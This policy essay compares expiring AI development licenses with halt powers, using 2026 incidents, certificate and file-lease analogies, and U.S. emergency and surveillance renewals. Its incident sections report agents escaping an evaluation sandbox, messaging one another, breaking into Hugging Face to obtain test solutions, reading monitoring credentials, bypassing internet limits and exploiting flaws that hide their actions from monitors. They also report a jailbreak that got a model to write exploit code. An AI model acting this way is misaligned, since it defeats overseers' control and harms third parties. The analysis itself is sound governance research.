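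By contrast, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and developers use it to improve a model's ability to reason and act on its own. Under this requirement, a developer partway through a run would have to make a convincing safety case to continue. If it could not, the run would stop even if nobody had proved that the model was dangerous.

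How close a safety-case requirement comes to a default-off permission depends on how often the developer must submit a safety case and who judges it. A single safety case at the start of a three-month run would work like a one-time approval. If the developer needed a new one every two weeks, and an outside authority had to accept it each time, an alarming result could delay the next stretch of training within days. If the developer's own managers judged the safety cases, they could decide that last month's was still good enough.

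## How long decisions to halt took in 2026

An expiry date on permission is worth having only if people would otherwise be slow to order a stop. Between June and September 2026, the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI all stopped frontier AI work at short notice. Enough dates are public to estimate how much of the time went to detecting the problem, deliberating, issuing the order and complying with it.

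### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It also gave a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Friday, June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

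The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. The date the government saw the report is not public. If the researchers did their work after the release, then finding the jailbreak, deliberating and issuing the order took at most three days in total.

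The count is longer if it starts with the earlier model, Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its hacking ability, and HSF Kramer says the company let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology firms and the US government test it. Anthropic then worked with several agencies while they prepared the executive order of June 2, and government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. Officials therefore knew at least six weeks before the controls that this family of models could find and exploit software flaws.

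The government took six weeks or more to act if the danger is taken to be the ability to hack, and days if it is taken to be a hole in the safeguards of a model that anyone could use. Nearly all of the longer delay was deliberation, but there was no public product to withdraw during those weeks, and officials spent them designing a voluntary scheme with government reviews of up to 30 days.

Once the controls took effect, the models stayed off unless the government acted, so Anthropic had a strong reason to seek a quick decision. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26, after 14 days, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable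 5 the next day.

The quick decision may also have been a poor one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in saying so, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. It also says government researchers who later tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong. An official who has to decide within three days may not have time for such tests.

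The case is weak evidence of how fast a government could stop training. As Anthropic describes it, the directive concerned access to two finished models, and the company could still work on their successors.

### Why people call the result licensing

President Trump's June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days after he issued it, the government shut off Fable 5. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its new GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

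The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes this as licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) because the executive branch decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The government did not order OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but the company had just seen it shut off a competitor's product.

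The think tank supports giving the president a temporary power to restrict models and concedes that the June action may have been legitimate, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of any statute. Londoño (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, describes the arrangement similarly, despite opposing government approval before release. Londoño calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one. Developers cannot look up what would make a model safe enough, and they have no clear way to appeal.

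A developer that hears nothing from the White House may legally release its model. But OpenAI held back the wide release until the administration agreed, so under the silence test the arrangement worked like a license in practice. Nobody has reported that these clearances expire.

Both think tanks propose remedies that would slow the government down. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants published reasons and a chance for scientists and industry to object. The June order was fast partly because it lacked all this; Anthropic says the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. A fairer process for ordering a halt would probably take longer at the deliberation or order stage, which strengthens the argument for setting an end date in advance.

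Anthropic also chose to negotiate rather than sue. HSF Kramer describes the controls as the first use of export law to restrict foreign access to frontier models, so their legality was open to challenge. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did challenge them in court. If Anthropic had won a suspension of the order on its first day, the government's quick decision would not have stayed in force.

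### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI took weeks to stop a dangerous evaluation, even though it had full authority over its own computers. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) can exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find solutions to the test.

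OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first signs to May. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and by May 26 some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, 54 days before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. The report does not make clear whether that team could have ordered a stop, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messages. Most of this delay was therefore a delay in detection, because the information had not reached the people who could act on it.

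On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym. The on-call staff considered the activity and wrongly advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. More time would not necessarily have helped them, but a rule that required the run to stop until someone had explained the activity might have.

The company briefly stopped the work in July. After agents overloaded the software store, responders found on July 5 that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and let cyber evaluations resume on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8. The work restarted quickly because staff had fixed the flaw they knew about.

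Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected, not realizing that its own agents were responsible. The alert that led to a halt came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and linked the agents to the break-in on July 20. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Detection took eight days from the start of the attack. Deciding on and ordering the halt took less than an afternoon, but the agents did more damage in that time.

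Compliance took days, although saving a checkpoint takes minutes. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models most responsible for the attack. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model in question. On July 29 staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. Even a developer that wants to comply may not know where every copy of a model is running when it has many copies.

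### Pauses without a starting date

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as already over, so it must have begun by August 4, at most 15 days after the company traced the attack on July 20. The post gives no starting date, so the delay may have been much shorter. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also paused some uses of frontier models where runs could execute code or reach the internet.

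OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, restarting on August 28 once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI had decided that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and added stricter monitoring. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

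Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Mythos 5. "Several weeks" is too vague to separate the time Anthropic took to decide from the time training was stopped.

An authority outside the company may learn of an incident later still. Nolan (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Unless OpenAI told officials privately, a government with the power to halt development would still have been in the detection stage during those weeks.

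### The September 20 alert

In its August post, OpenAI described a small default-off rule of its own. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, so disagreement about the alarm should lead to a pause.

A month later, a research agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the company's account of what followed. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were then unsure whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, they exceeded it by about two hours. The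 failed automatic stop was a problem of compliance and the confusion that followed was one of deliberation, although the company already had a written rule for what to do when staff were unsure.

OpenAI then extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The incident had disproved its safety case's assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The exact date of the wider decision is unclear, but the company made it by September 25, at most five days after the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as counting 11 days to the restart on October 1. That count starts on September 20, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run.

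The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. A day before the disclosure, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had described flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

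### Where the time went

| Halt | Danger arose | Noticed | Decision | Work stopped | Restart | Longest known delay before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, or April for the hacking ability | Date of the government's first sight of the jailbreak not public | June 12 at the latest | June 12 | Partial on June 26; public on July 1 | Deliberation, if counted from April |
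| ExploitGym evaluation | July 11, with signs from May | July 19 | July 19 | From July 19 | Still off in OpenAI's August report | Detection, eight days or more |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | July 11 | July 20 | Not public | By August 4 | By August 18; largest run on August 28 | Unknown |
| September training run | September 20 | Time of the first alert not public | Within about 2.5 hours of acknowledgment | Same time | None planned | Deliberation and compliance |
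| OpenAI's wider September pause | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | By September 25 | October 1 | Deliberation, up to five days |

The dates suggest that people can decide to stop work within hours or days when they already have the authority to do so, as the Commerce Department did under export law and OpenAI did on its own machines. Detecting a problem sometimes takes longer than deciding what to do about it. In the Hugging Face case, eight days passed before the alert and another five and a half hours before the stop, so a faster decision would have saved only those last hours.

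These are only a few cases, and most of the dates come from the companies involved. The table also leaves out dangers nobody has noticed and arguments that ended in a decision to continue, such as the one on June 27, so it probably makes detection and deliberation look faster than they usually are.

None of these cases was a fast takeoff, in which deciding to halt might well take longer. Hugging Face could report a break-in, and Amazon's researchers could demonstrate a jailbreak. But if an AI system began to speed up its developer's research, the first sign might be a run of unusually good results, which the developer would be reluctant to treat as a reason to stop. The 2026 halts were also short, and nobody had to decide whether to impose a multi-year halt on frontier development.

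## Whether expiry removes the delay of deciding

The main argument for expiring licenses fits in four lines:

1. Under a halt power, development stops only if somebody decides to stop it.
2. Such decisions are slow.
3. When a license expires, development stops without anyone deciding to stop it.
4. Expiring licenses therefore remove the delay of deciding.

Even if the premises were all true, expiry would not necessarily remove the delay. A license ends on a fixed date, and a danger may arise long before it. Development could then continue until that date, and the wait could be longer or shorter than the time needed to decide to stop.

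### Who has to agree

Halting needs a decision almost by definition, because a halt power has no effect until somebody uses it. A developer can also stop on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, but then its executives have to decide, and they have more to lose than a regulator. The exceptions are stops that people arrange in advance, such as an expiry date or software that ends a training run when an agent reaches the internet.

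Decisions to halt are only sometimes slow. In the 2026 cases, people mostly decided within hours or days of learning about a problem, but an argument over whether a fast takeoff had begun could last far longer. A drafter does not know which kind of case will arise, so it is more useful to ask how slow a halt power would have to be before expiry worked better.

Someone still has to decide whether to renew an expiring license, with the same evidence and disagreement they would face in deciding whether to halt development. This makes the claim that expiry stops development without a decision the argument's weakest premise. Expiry does change what happens if the decision-makers cannot agree. Suppose a five-member board needs three votes to act. Two members think a model is dangerous, two think it is safe, and the fifth is undecided and abstains. Neither side has three votes, so training continues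 if the board must vote to halt it and stops if the board must vote to renew the license.

A single official cannot be deadlocked in this way. But if she does not sign the renewal, thousands of expensive chips will stand idle from the expiry date, and the developer's lawyers have probably reminded her of that date several times. An official who is unsure whether to use a halt power avoids blame by doing nothing, while one who is unsure whether to renew a license may avoid it by signing. If so, the danger continues until she is confident enough to refuse, and refusing may be as hard as ordering a halt.

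Expiry removes the need for a decision only if regulators who are in doubt let the license lapse instead of renewing it. A statute can encourage this by requiring a majority vote and a written finding for each renewal. It also has to prevent the old license from staying in force while a renewal is under review.

### A simple model of the wait

A small model shows how much depends on routine renewal. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

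Let T be the term of the license. A danger arises at a random moment during a term, so the next expiry is on average T/2 away. At each expiry there is a chance q of routine renewal. Suppose q is the same every time and each renewal is independent of the last. The chance of at least one routine renewal is q, the chance of at least two is q², and so on. The expected number is q + q² + q³ + …, which equals q/(1−q), and each of these renewals adds a full term. So:

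mean wait for a lapse = T × (1/2 + q/(1−q))

With a 90-day term, the mean wait is 45 days if the authority never renews out of routine, 135 days at q = 0.5, and 405 days at q = 0.8. These figures exclude the time needed to comply. The training run in the earlier example lasted 120 days, so an authority that wrongly renewed four times out of five would usually let the developer finish.

To compare this with a halt power, let H be the time from the moment the danger arises until an order to stop takes effect. Expiry is faster on average if

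q < (2H − T) / (2H + T)

If it takes 90 days to order a halt, a 30-day permission term stops development sooner on average as long as q, the chance of renewal at each expiry, is below about 0.71. A 90-day term is faster only if q is below one third. A term of 180 days or more is never faster on average, because the average wait for the first expiry is already at least 90 days.

By the same formula, expiry is faster on average than a halt power only if the license term is less than twice the time the halt power would need. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym evaluation about eight days after its agents started attacking Hugging Face. A license would have needed a term of less than 16 days to stop the evaluation sooner on average, even with no routine renewals.

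Detection is part of H under a halt power, and it also affects q under a license, because officials who have not noticed a danger usually have no reason to refuse a renewal. The exception is when the developer must prove that its work is safe and fails to do so.

### Halting in time

An average is a poor measure if a late halt achieves little. In *The Closing Window* (MIRI, 2026), Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because they may be unable to contain one that already exists. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to another country. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, but a few can run it. A license that lapses the week after training ends may therefore offer almost no protection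 against that model.

Suppose, then, that a halt must come within 60 days of a danger arising to be in time. Under a 90-day term, the chance that an expiry falls in that window is 60/90, or two thirds. If q is 0.5, half of those expiries end in routine renewal, so the halt comes in time only one time in three. Under a 30-day term, two expiries fall in every 60-day window. The license survives only if both end in routine renewal, which happens one time in four, so the halt comes in time three times in four.

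The table gives the mean wait for a lapse and the chance that the lapse comes within 60 days.

| Term | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days; 100% | 15 days; 98% | 45 days; 74% |
| 30 days | 15 days; 100% | 45 days; 75% | 135 days; 36% |
| 90 days | 45 days; 67% | 135 days; 33% | 405 days; 13% |
| One year | 183 days; 16% | 548 days; 8% | 1,643 days; 3% |

The better rule can depend on which of the two measures is used. A halt power that always took 90 days would have a shorter average wait than a 90-day license at q = 0.5 (90 days against 135). But it would never stop anything within the 60-day window, while the license would do so a third of the time. The license is probably the better choice here for someone who worries mostly about a fast takeoff, and the halt power is better for someone who worries about dangers that grow slowly.

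### Why shorter terms help less than the table suggests

The figures for short terms depend heavily on the assumption that each renewal is independent of the last. That is unlikely, because officials who rely on a flawed test for deception in March will probably rely on it again in April.

In an extreme case, the authority would catch half of all dangers at the first renewal and never catch the other half, however often it looked. For the first renewal, q is still 0.5, but the chance of a halt within 60 days is 50% under both a 30-day term and a ten-day term, where the table gives 75% and 98%. Shorter terms do not help because the authority repeats the same mistakes at every renewal. Half of the licenses never lapse, so the mean wait is infinite.

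Errors can also become less likely over time. Officials who dismiss one odd test result in March may refuse to sign in April after a second one. Then q falls with each renewal, and short terms do better than they would if q were constant.

Shorter terms also mean more work for the authority. Ten licensees with 90-day terms need about 41 reviews a year. With 30-day terms they need about 122, and with ten-day terms 365. Suppose the authority can do 60 careful reviews a year and has to hurry the rest. A careful review misses a danger 20% of the time and a hurried one 90% of the time. With 90-day terms every review is careful, and the mean wait until a review catches a danger is about 68 days. With 30-day terms about half of the reviews are hurried, the average miss rate rises to about 55%, and the wait is about 52 days. With ten-day terms five reviews in six are hurried, and the wait is about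 42 days. In this example, nine times as many applications shorten the wait by less than 40%. Estimating how often real authorities renew out of routine would require evidence from other licensing systems.

A developer knows when its license ends and can schedule its riskiest work, such as letting a new model take over its research, for the day after a renewal. The first expiry is then a full term away, and the mean wait rises to T/(1−q). With a 90-day term and q = 0.5, the wait is 180 days, compared with 135 if the danger arises at a random moment. The developer might do this without trying to evade oversight, since a sensible manager would also want a fresh license before starting an expensive new phase.

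A known date is useful to lobbyists too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers fixed time limits for a treaty that caps the computation used in training. Signatories would vote on an extension when the limit was reached. He sees advantages, since anyone can verify that a date has arrived, but he warns that interested parties could coordinate their pressure around it. Developers who expected the treaty to end could also spend the last months preparing to expand. Finke is discussing a restriction that expires rather than a permission, but lobbyists would have a date to work toward in either case, and under a licensing system they would get a new one every term.

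### Leases on computer files

Computer scientists worked out a similar trade-off in the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses how to keep copies of files up to date on a network. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file instead of fetching it from the central server each time, but it may then keep using an outdated copy after somebody changes the original.

In their solution, the server grants the workstation a lease, say for ten seconds. During that time, nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. When a change comes in, the server sends every leaseholder a request to approve it and discard its own copy. If a workstation has crashed or the network has failed, the server gets no answer, so it waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change.

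The server can request the early release of a lease or, if it gets no reply, wait for the lease to expire, much as an authority can order a halt or let a permission lapse. The revised version of the Andrew file system, built at Carnegie Mellon University, in effect used leases without an end date. The server was supposed to notify workstations when a file changed. A workstation that missed the message could keep using the old copy, and only a check every ten minutes limited the error.

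Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should last. If each of N workstations reads a file R times a second, and a lease lasts t seconds, the server handles about

2NR / (1 + R × t)

messages a second to keep leases current, apart from small corrections for message delays and clock error. They measured R at 0.864 reads a second. For a single workstation, that gives about 1.7 messages a second without leases, 0.18 with ten-second leases and 0.06 with thirty-second leases. Ten seconds removes about 90% of the traffic, and tripling the term removes only another 7% or so. The total load on the server at ten seconds is within 5% of what leases without an end date would achieve. A very short term is therefore nearly free.

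The same reasoning leads to longer terms for AI licenses, because a renewal takes weeks of expert work instead of two short messages. A drafter could still look for the point beyond which a longer term saves little work. For ten licensees, going from a 30-day to a 90-day term saves about 81 reviews a year, while going from 90 to 150 days saves only about 16 more.

An AI statute could also copy the way the design handles pending changes. While a change to a file is waiting, the server grants no new leases on that file, because otherwise workstations could keep renewing and the change might wait forever. The equivalent rule for AI would bar the authority from renewing a license while a report of serious danger was unresolved. This would bring q close to zero for dangers that somebody had reported. But a competitor could then block a renewal by filing a report just before expiry, so someone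 would need the power to dismiss baseless reports quickly. That would bring back a decision, although a smaller one than whether to stop a company's training.

The comparison is limited because, as Gray and Cheriton acknowledge, leases protect against machines that crash and messages that get lost, but not against a machine that misbehaves. Even a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. A developer hiding a training run is far outside what leases were designed to handle.

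### Web certificates

Website security is a larger test, because an entire industry is now shifting from orders toward expiry. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document confirming that the site controls the address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If a thief steals a certificate's secret key, or the issuer discovers it made a mistake, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, which is the equivalent of a halt order.

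Revoking a website's certificate often fails. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposal to the body in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, explains why. To find out whether a certificate is still good, a browser has to contact another computer, which may be slow or unavailable. Issuers also do not revoke every bad certificate, and they miss deadlines even when they know exactly which ones are bad. Expiry dates, by contrast, are "incredibly reliable", since the browser only has to check the date on its own clock.

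On this reasoning the forum voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, as did all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla). Five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the steps: 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027, and 47 days from March 15, 2029.

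The ballot also tightens routine renewal. Issuers can currently renew a certificate using an old check that the applicant controls its web address, but by 2029 that check must be no more than ten days old. An AI licensing law could similarly exclude safety tests above a certain age, or tests of an earlier checkpoint. Requiring fresh tests would stop officials from approving a model that nobody had examined, though it would not fix a flawed testing method.

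The nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt has gone further. It still gives most sites 90-day certificates (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*), but in January 2026 it made 160-hour certificates available to everyone (McPherrin 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). According to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from its parent organization ISRG, these certificates do not include the addresses a browser would use to look up a revocation, so expiry has entirely replaced revocation for them.

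### When DigiCert tried to revoke 83,267 certificates

A July 2024 incident at the certificate authority DigiCert shows how a halt power works when many customers depend on the thing to be halted. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report, explains that one step in checking who controlled certain web addresses had left out an underscore. The rules required DigiCert to revoke all 83,267 affected certificates within 24 hours. The company had a list of them and a contractual right to revoke them, so it had nothing left to detect and, on paper, no decision to make.

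The revocation took five days. Some customers mistook the warning email for a scam, and others said they never received it. Most customers could not replace their certificates within a day. Alegeus Technologies, a health industry company, went to court, and a judge blocked the revocation of its certificates about 20 hours after the notice went out, according to the timeline in *Dealing with TROs* (2025), a CA/Browser Forum presentation on temporary restraining orders.

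DigiCert then tried to work out which customers faced a genuine emergency, but so many reported exceptional circumstances that the reviews overwhelmed its staff, and the company gave nearly everyone until August 3. A representative of Google Chrome replied that Chrome had worried before about late revocation becoming routine. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post on the lawsuit, notes that Chrome had announced a month earlier that it would stop trusting Entrust, another issuer, many of whose failures were also late revocations.

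This supports the premise that decisions to stop something are slow, even with a deadline and clear authority. But expiry would have been slower than DigiCert's late and contested revocation, which took five days, at every maximum term the industry has adopted. If the certificates had been valid for 47 days, with issue dates spread evenly over that period, they would have had more than 23 days left on average. Under the 398-day limit in force at the time, the average could have been as high as 199 days. Only the six-day certificates, with about 80 hours left on average, would have been faster than revocation. The ballot describes revocation as complementary to shorter terms.

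Another difference from AI is that computers do the renewing. ISRG says that six-day certificates practically require automation. A computer checks whether the applicant controls the address and, if so, issues the certificate. Nobody checks whether the site is honest, so for fraud q is close to 1. If an AI license lasted only a few days, a fixed set of automated tests would probably run before each renewal, and officials would sign whatever passed. That could still be useful for dangers the tests measure well, such as hacking ability, as long as nobody took a renewal to mean that the model was safe in general.

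### Expiry with an emergency halt power

A halt power and an expiring license each cover cases the other misses, so a law that includes both should do better than a law with only one.

Suppose, in the model, that the evidence is clear in half of all cases and officials order a halt within 10 days, while in the other half they never agree. With a 60-day window, the halt power alone stops development in time in half of all cases, and a 90-day license alone, with q = 0.5, does so in a third. With both, the halt power covers the clear cases and expiry stops development in time in a third of the deadlocked ones, so the total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or two thirds. If the law required a majority for renewal, a deadlocked board could not renew, so expiry would stop development in time in two thirds of the deadlocked cases and the total would rise to five sixths.

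Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes both expiring licenses and orders to stop in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay. A regulator would license computation in small amounts and could turn a model off by withholding the next license. A judge could also order a halt to training or use that endangers the public. Expiry also has a technical advantage when licensing is built into chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a machine's owner can block a signal telling it to stop, so a license that runs out is the only reliable way to turn the machine off remotely.

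The law also treats a mid-term halt differently from expiry, because a halt takes away a permission the developer still holds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* discusses a US Supreme Court case about Georgia suspending the driver's licenses of uninsured motorists after an accident. The state had to offer fair procedures first, and a court might similarly require a hearing before the government ended an AI license. According to the paper, courts would probably allow immediate termination in an emergency, since they have allowed immediate action against diseased food. The government could therefore use an emergency power quickly where the danger was obvious. In a doubtful case, the hearing could take weeks, and the license might expire before the hearing ended.

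Officials who hold both powers might use each less carefully. An official who can stop a run at any time may see less harm in renewing its license, and one who knows that a license ends in three weeks may prefer to wait instead of issuing an order that the developer will challenge. The first habit raises q, and the second delays use of the halt power. A statute could make both less likely by requiring officials to ignore the expiry date when deciding on an emergency order and to ignore the emergency power when deciding on a renewal, though it is doubtful that they would think that way.

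### The delays that remain

An expiry rule cannot halt development until a legislature has created the licenses that would expire. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. In the certificate industry, nobody voted against shorter terms, but the industry still gave itself nearly four years to cut them to 47 days. To create AI licenses, lawmakers would have to settle many of the questions that now slow down a halt, such as how much risk justifies stopping a company's work. They would settle them once for all developers, but probably not quickly. If the danger arose before they finished, the government would have only the halt powers it already had.

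A lapse also does nothing to stop work that never had a license, so the authority has to detect a hidden run, decide what to do and enforce the decision, as it would under a halt power. Barnett lists several ways such work could become harder to find. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile hardware beforehand. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Searching is easier now than it is likely to be later, because most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers.

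AI methods can also improve substantially within a term. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over 90 days, that is a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. At the high end, a developer near the end of its term could do with the approved computation what would have taken 2.7 times as much when the authority reviewed its plans. These are estimates of past progress, and in a fast takeoff the change would be larger. Measuring the term in computation would shorten it when the developer added chips, but not when its software improved.

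Compliance may be somewhat quicker under expiry because everyone knows the date in advance. DigiCert's customers had a day's notice, and many did not see it. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were still finding checkpoints to shut down ten days after the first stop. A developer whose license ends on a known date can list every running copy beforehand and rehearse the shutdown, and an authority could require that list with each renewal application. Knowing the date also gives a dishonest developer time to hide a copy of the weights from inspectors.

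## Whether authorities renew out of routine

An expiry date is less useful the more often the authority renews licenses it should have let lapse. Nobody can measure this for frontier AI because no such licenses exist. But American national security law has used expiry dates for decades, and the record includes hundreds of renewals, a handful of lapses and a war that continued past its deadline.

### Ninety national emergencies

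A president who declares a national emergency gains extra powers, such as the power to freeze a foreign government's property. Under section 202(d) of the National Emergencies Act, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Formally, this is a default-off permission with a one-year term.

The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Presidents have had to renew it 47 times. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), is a few short paragraphs long. It gives as reasons that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the January 1981 agreements are still being carried out. A president could have given the same reasons in almost any year since 1981. The notice does not mention that the United States had gone to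 war with Iran in February.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 90 declarations up to January 2026 and what became of each. Presidents formally ended 32 of them, sometimes with an order that declared a replacement. Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, by joint resolution in April 2023. Another 42 were still in force after at least one renewal, and ten had no renewal on record, nearly all because they were less than a year old. The other five ended, or appear to have ended, because no president renewed them.

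These five lapses are weak evidence that expiry restrains anyone. One emergency, which protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, expired in June 2013, but a new emergency declared a year earlier already protected the same property. The president had revoked the prohibitions in a 1980 order against Iran long before its first anniversary. On his first day in office, President Biden suspended for 90 days a 2020 order on foreign equipment in the power grid, and nobody seems to have continued or terminated it afterward. The other two concerned the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the supply of critical minerals.

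One emergency also seems to have lapsed by accident. President Obama renewed a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, on January 13, 2017, about two months before its March anniversary. The next renewal came more than a year later, on March 12, 2018, so the Brennan Center counts the emergency as having technically lapsed for two months, although it is still in force today.

The 42 renewed emergencies had required about 570 renewals in total, one for each anniversary up to the latest notice. There were five lapses, so the renewal rate was above 99%. If an AI authority renewed dangerous licenses at that rate, a 90-day license would last more than 24 years on average before lapsing.

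But the rate doesn't show how many of those renewals were mistakes. Many of the emergencies support sanctions that successive presidents wanted to keep, and a president may have had good reasons that the notice left out. The arrangement is also unusually favorable to renewal because the president who signs the notice would otherwise lose the powers, as if an AI developer could extend its own license by publishing a page of text.

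### A surveillance law that lapsed while the surveillance continued

Renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act depends on more people. The law lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad and compels phone and internet companies to help. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans, which the FBI can search without showing a court probable cause. Because the law permits government activity, its expiry should stop that activity rather than free it from regulation.

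Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* explains that from 2008 on, Congress extended the law every time it was about to expire. In 2026 it was due to expire on April 20. The House rejected both an 18-month and a five-year extension, largely because some members wanted agencies to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. On April 17 Congress moved the date to April 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). It later agreed on a further 45-day extension.

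The two parties were close to another extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that Democrats then refused to support the extension because Pulte had no demonstrated national security experience. The law expired at the end of June 12. As with the chemical security program in 2023, the immediate cause of the lapse was a dispute over something other than the law itself.

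The surveillance continued after the law expired because the statute allows collection until the current court approval ends. A special court approves the program for a year at a time, and its latest approval lasts until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the lapse. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) reports that, in earlier renewals, the government reasoned that an order that was valid when issued stays in effect until its own end date.

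Some officials doubted that this would work in practice. Senator Chuck Grassley expected litigation and saw a real possibility that collection would stop for a time. Phone carriers warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal risk once the law had expired. However, KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a company that refused to cooperate could be fined $250,000 a day, and that the court had 30 days to resolve any challenge.

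So far the doubters appear to have been wrong. In November 2026 the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. He had little reason to play down the damage, because he still wanted the law renewed soon in case companies stopped cooperating.

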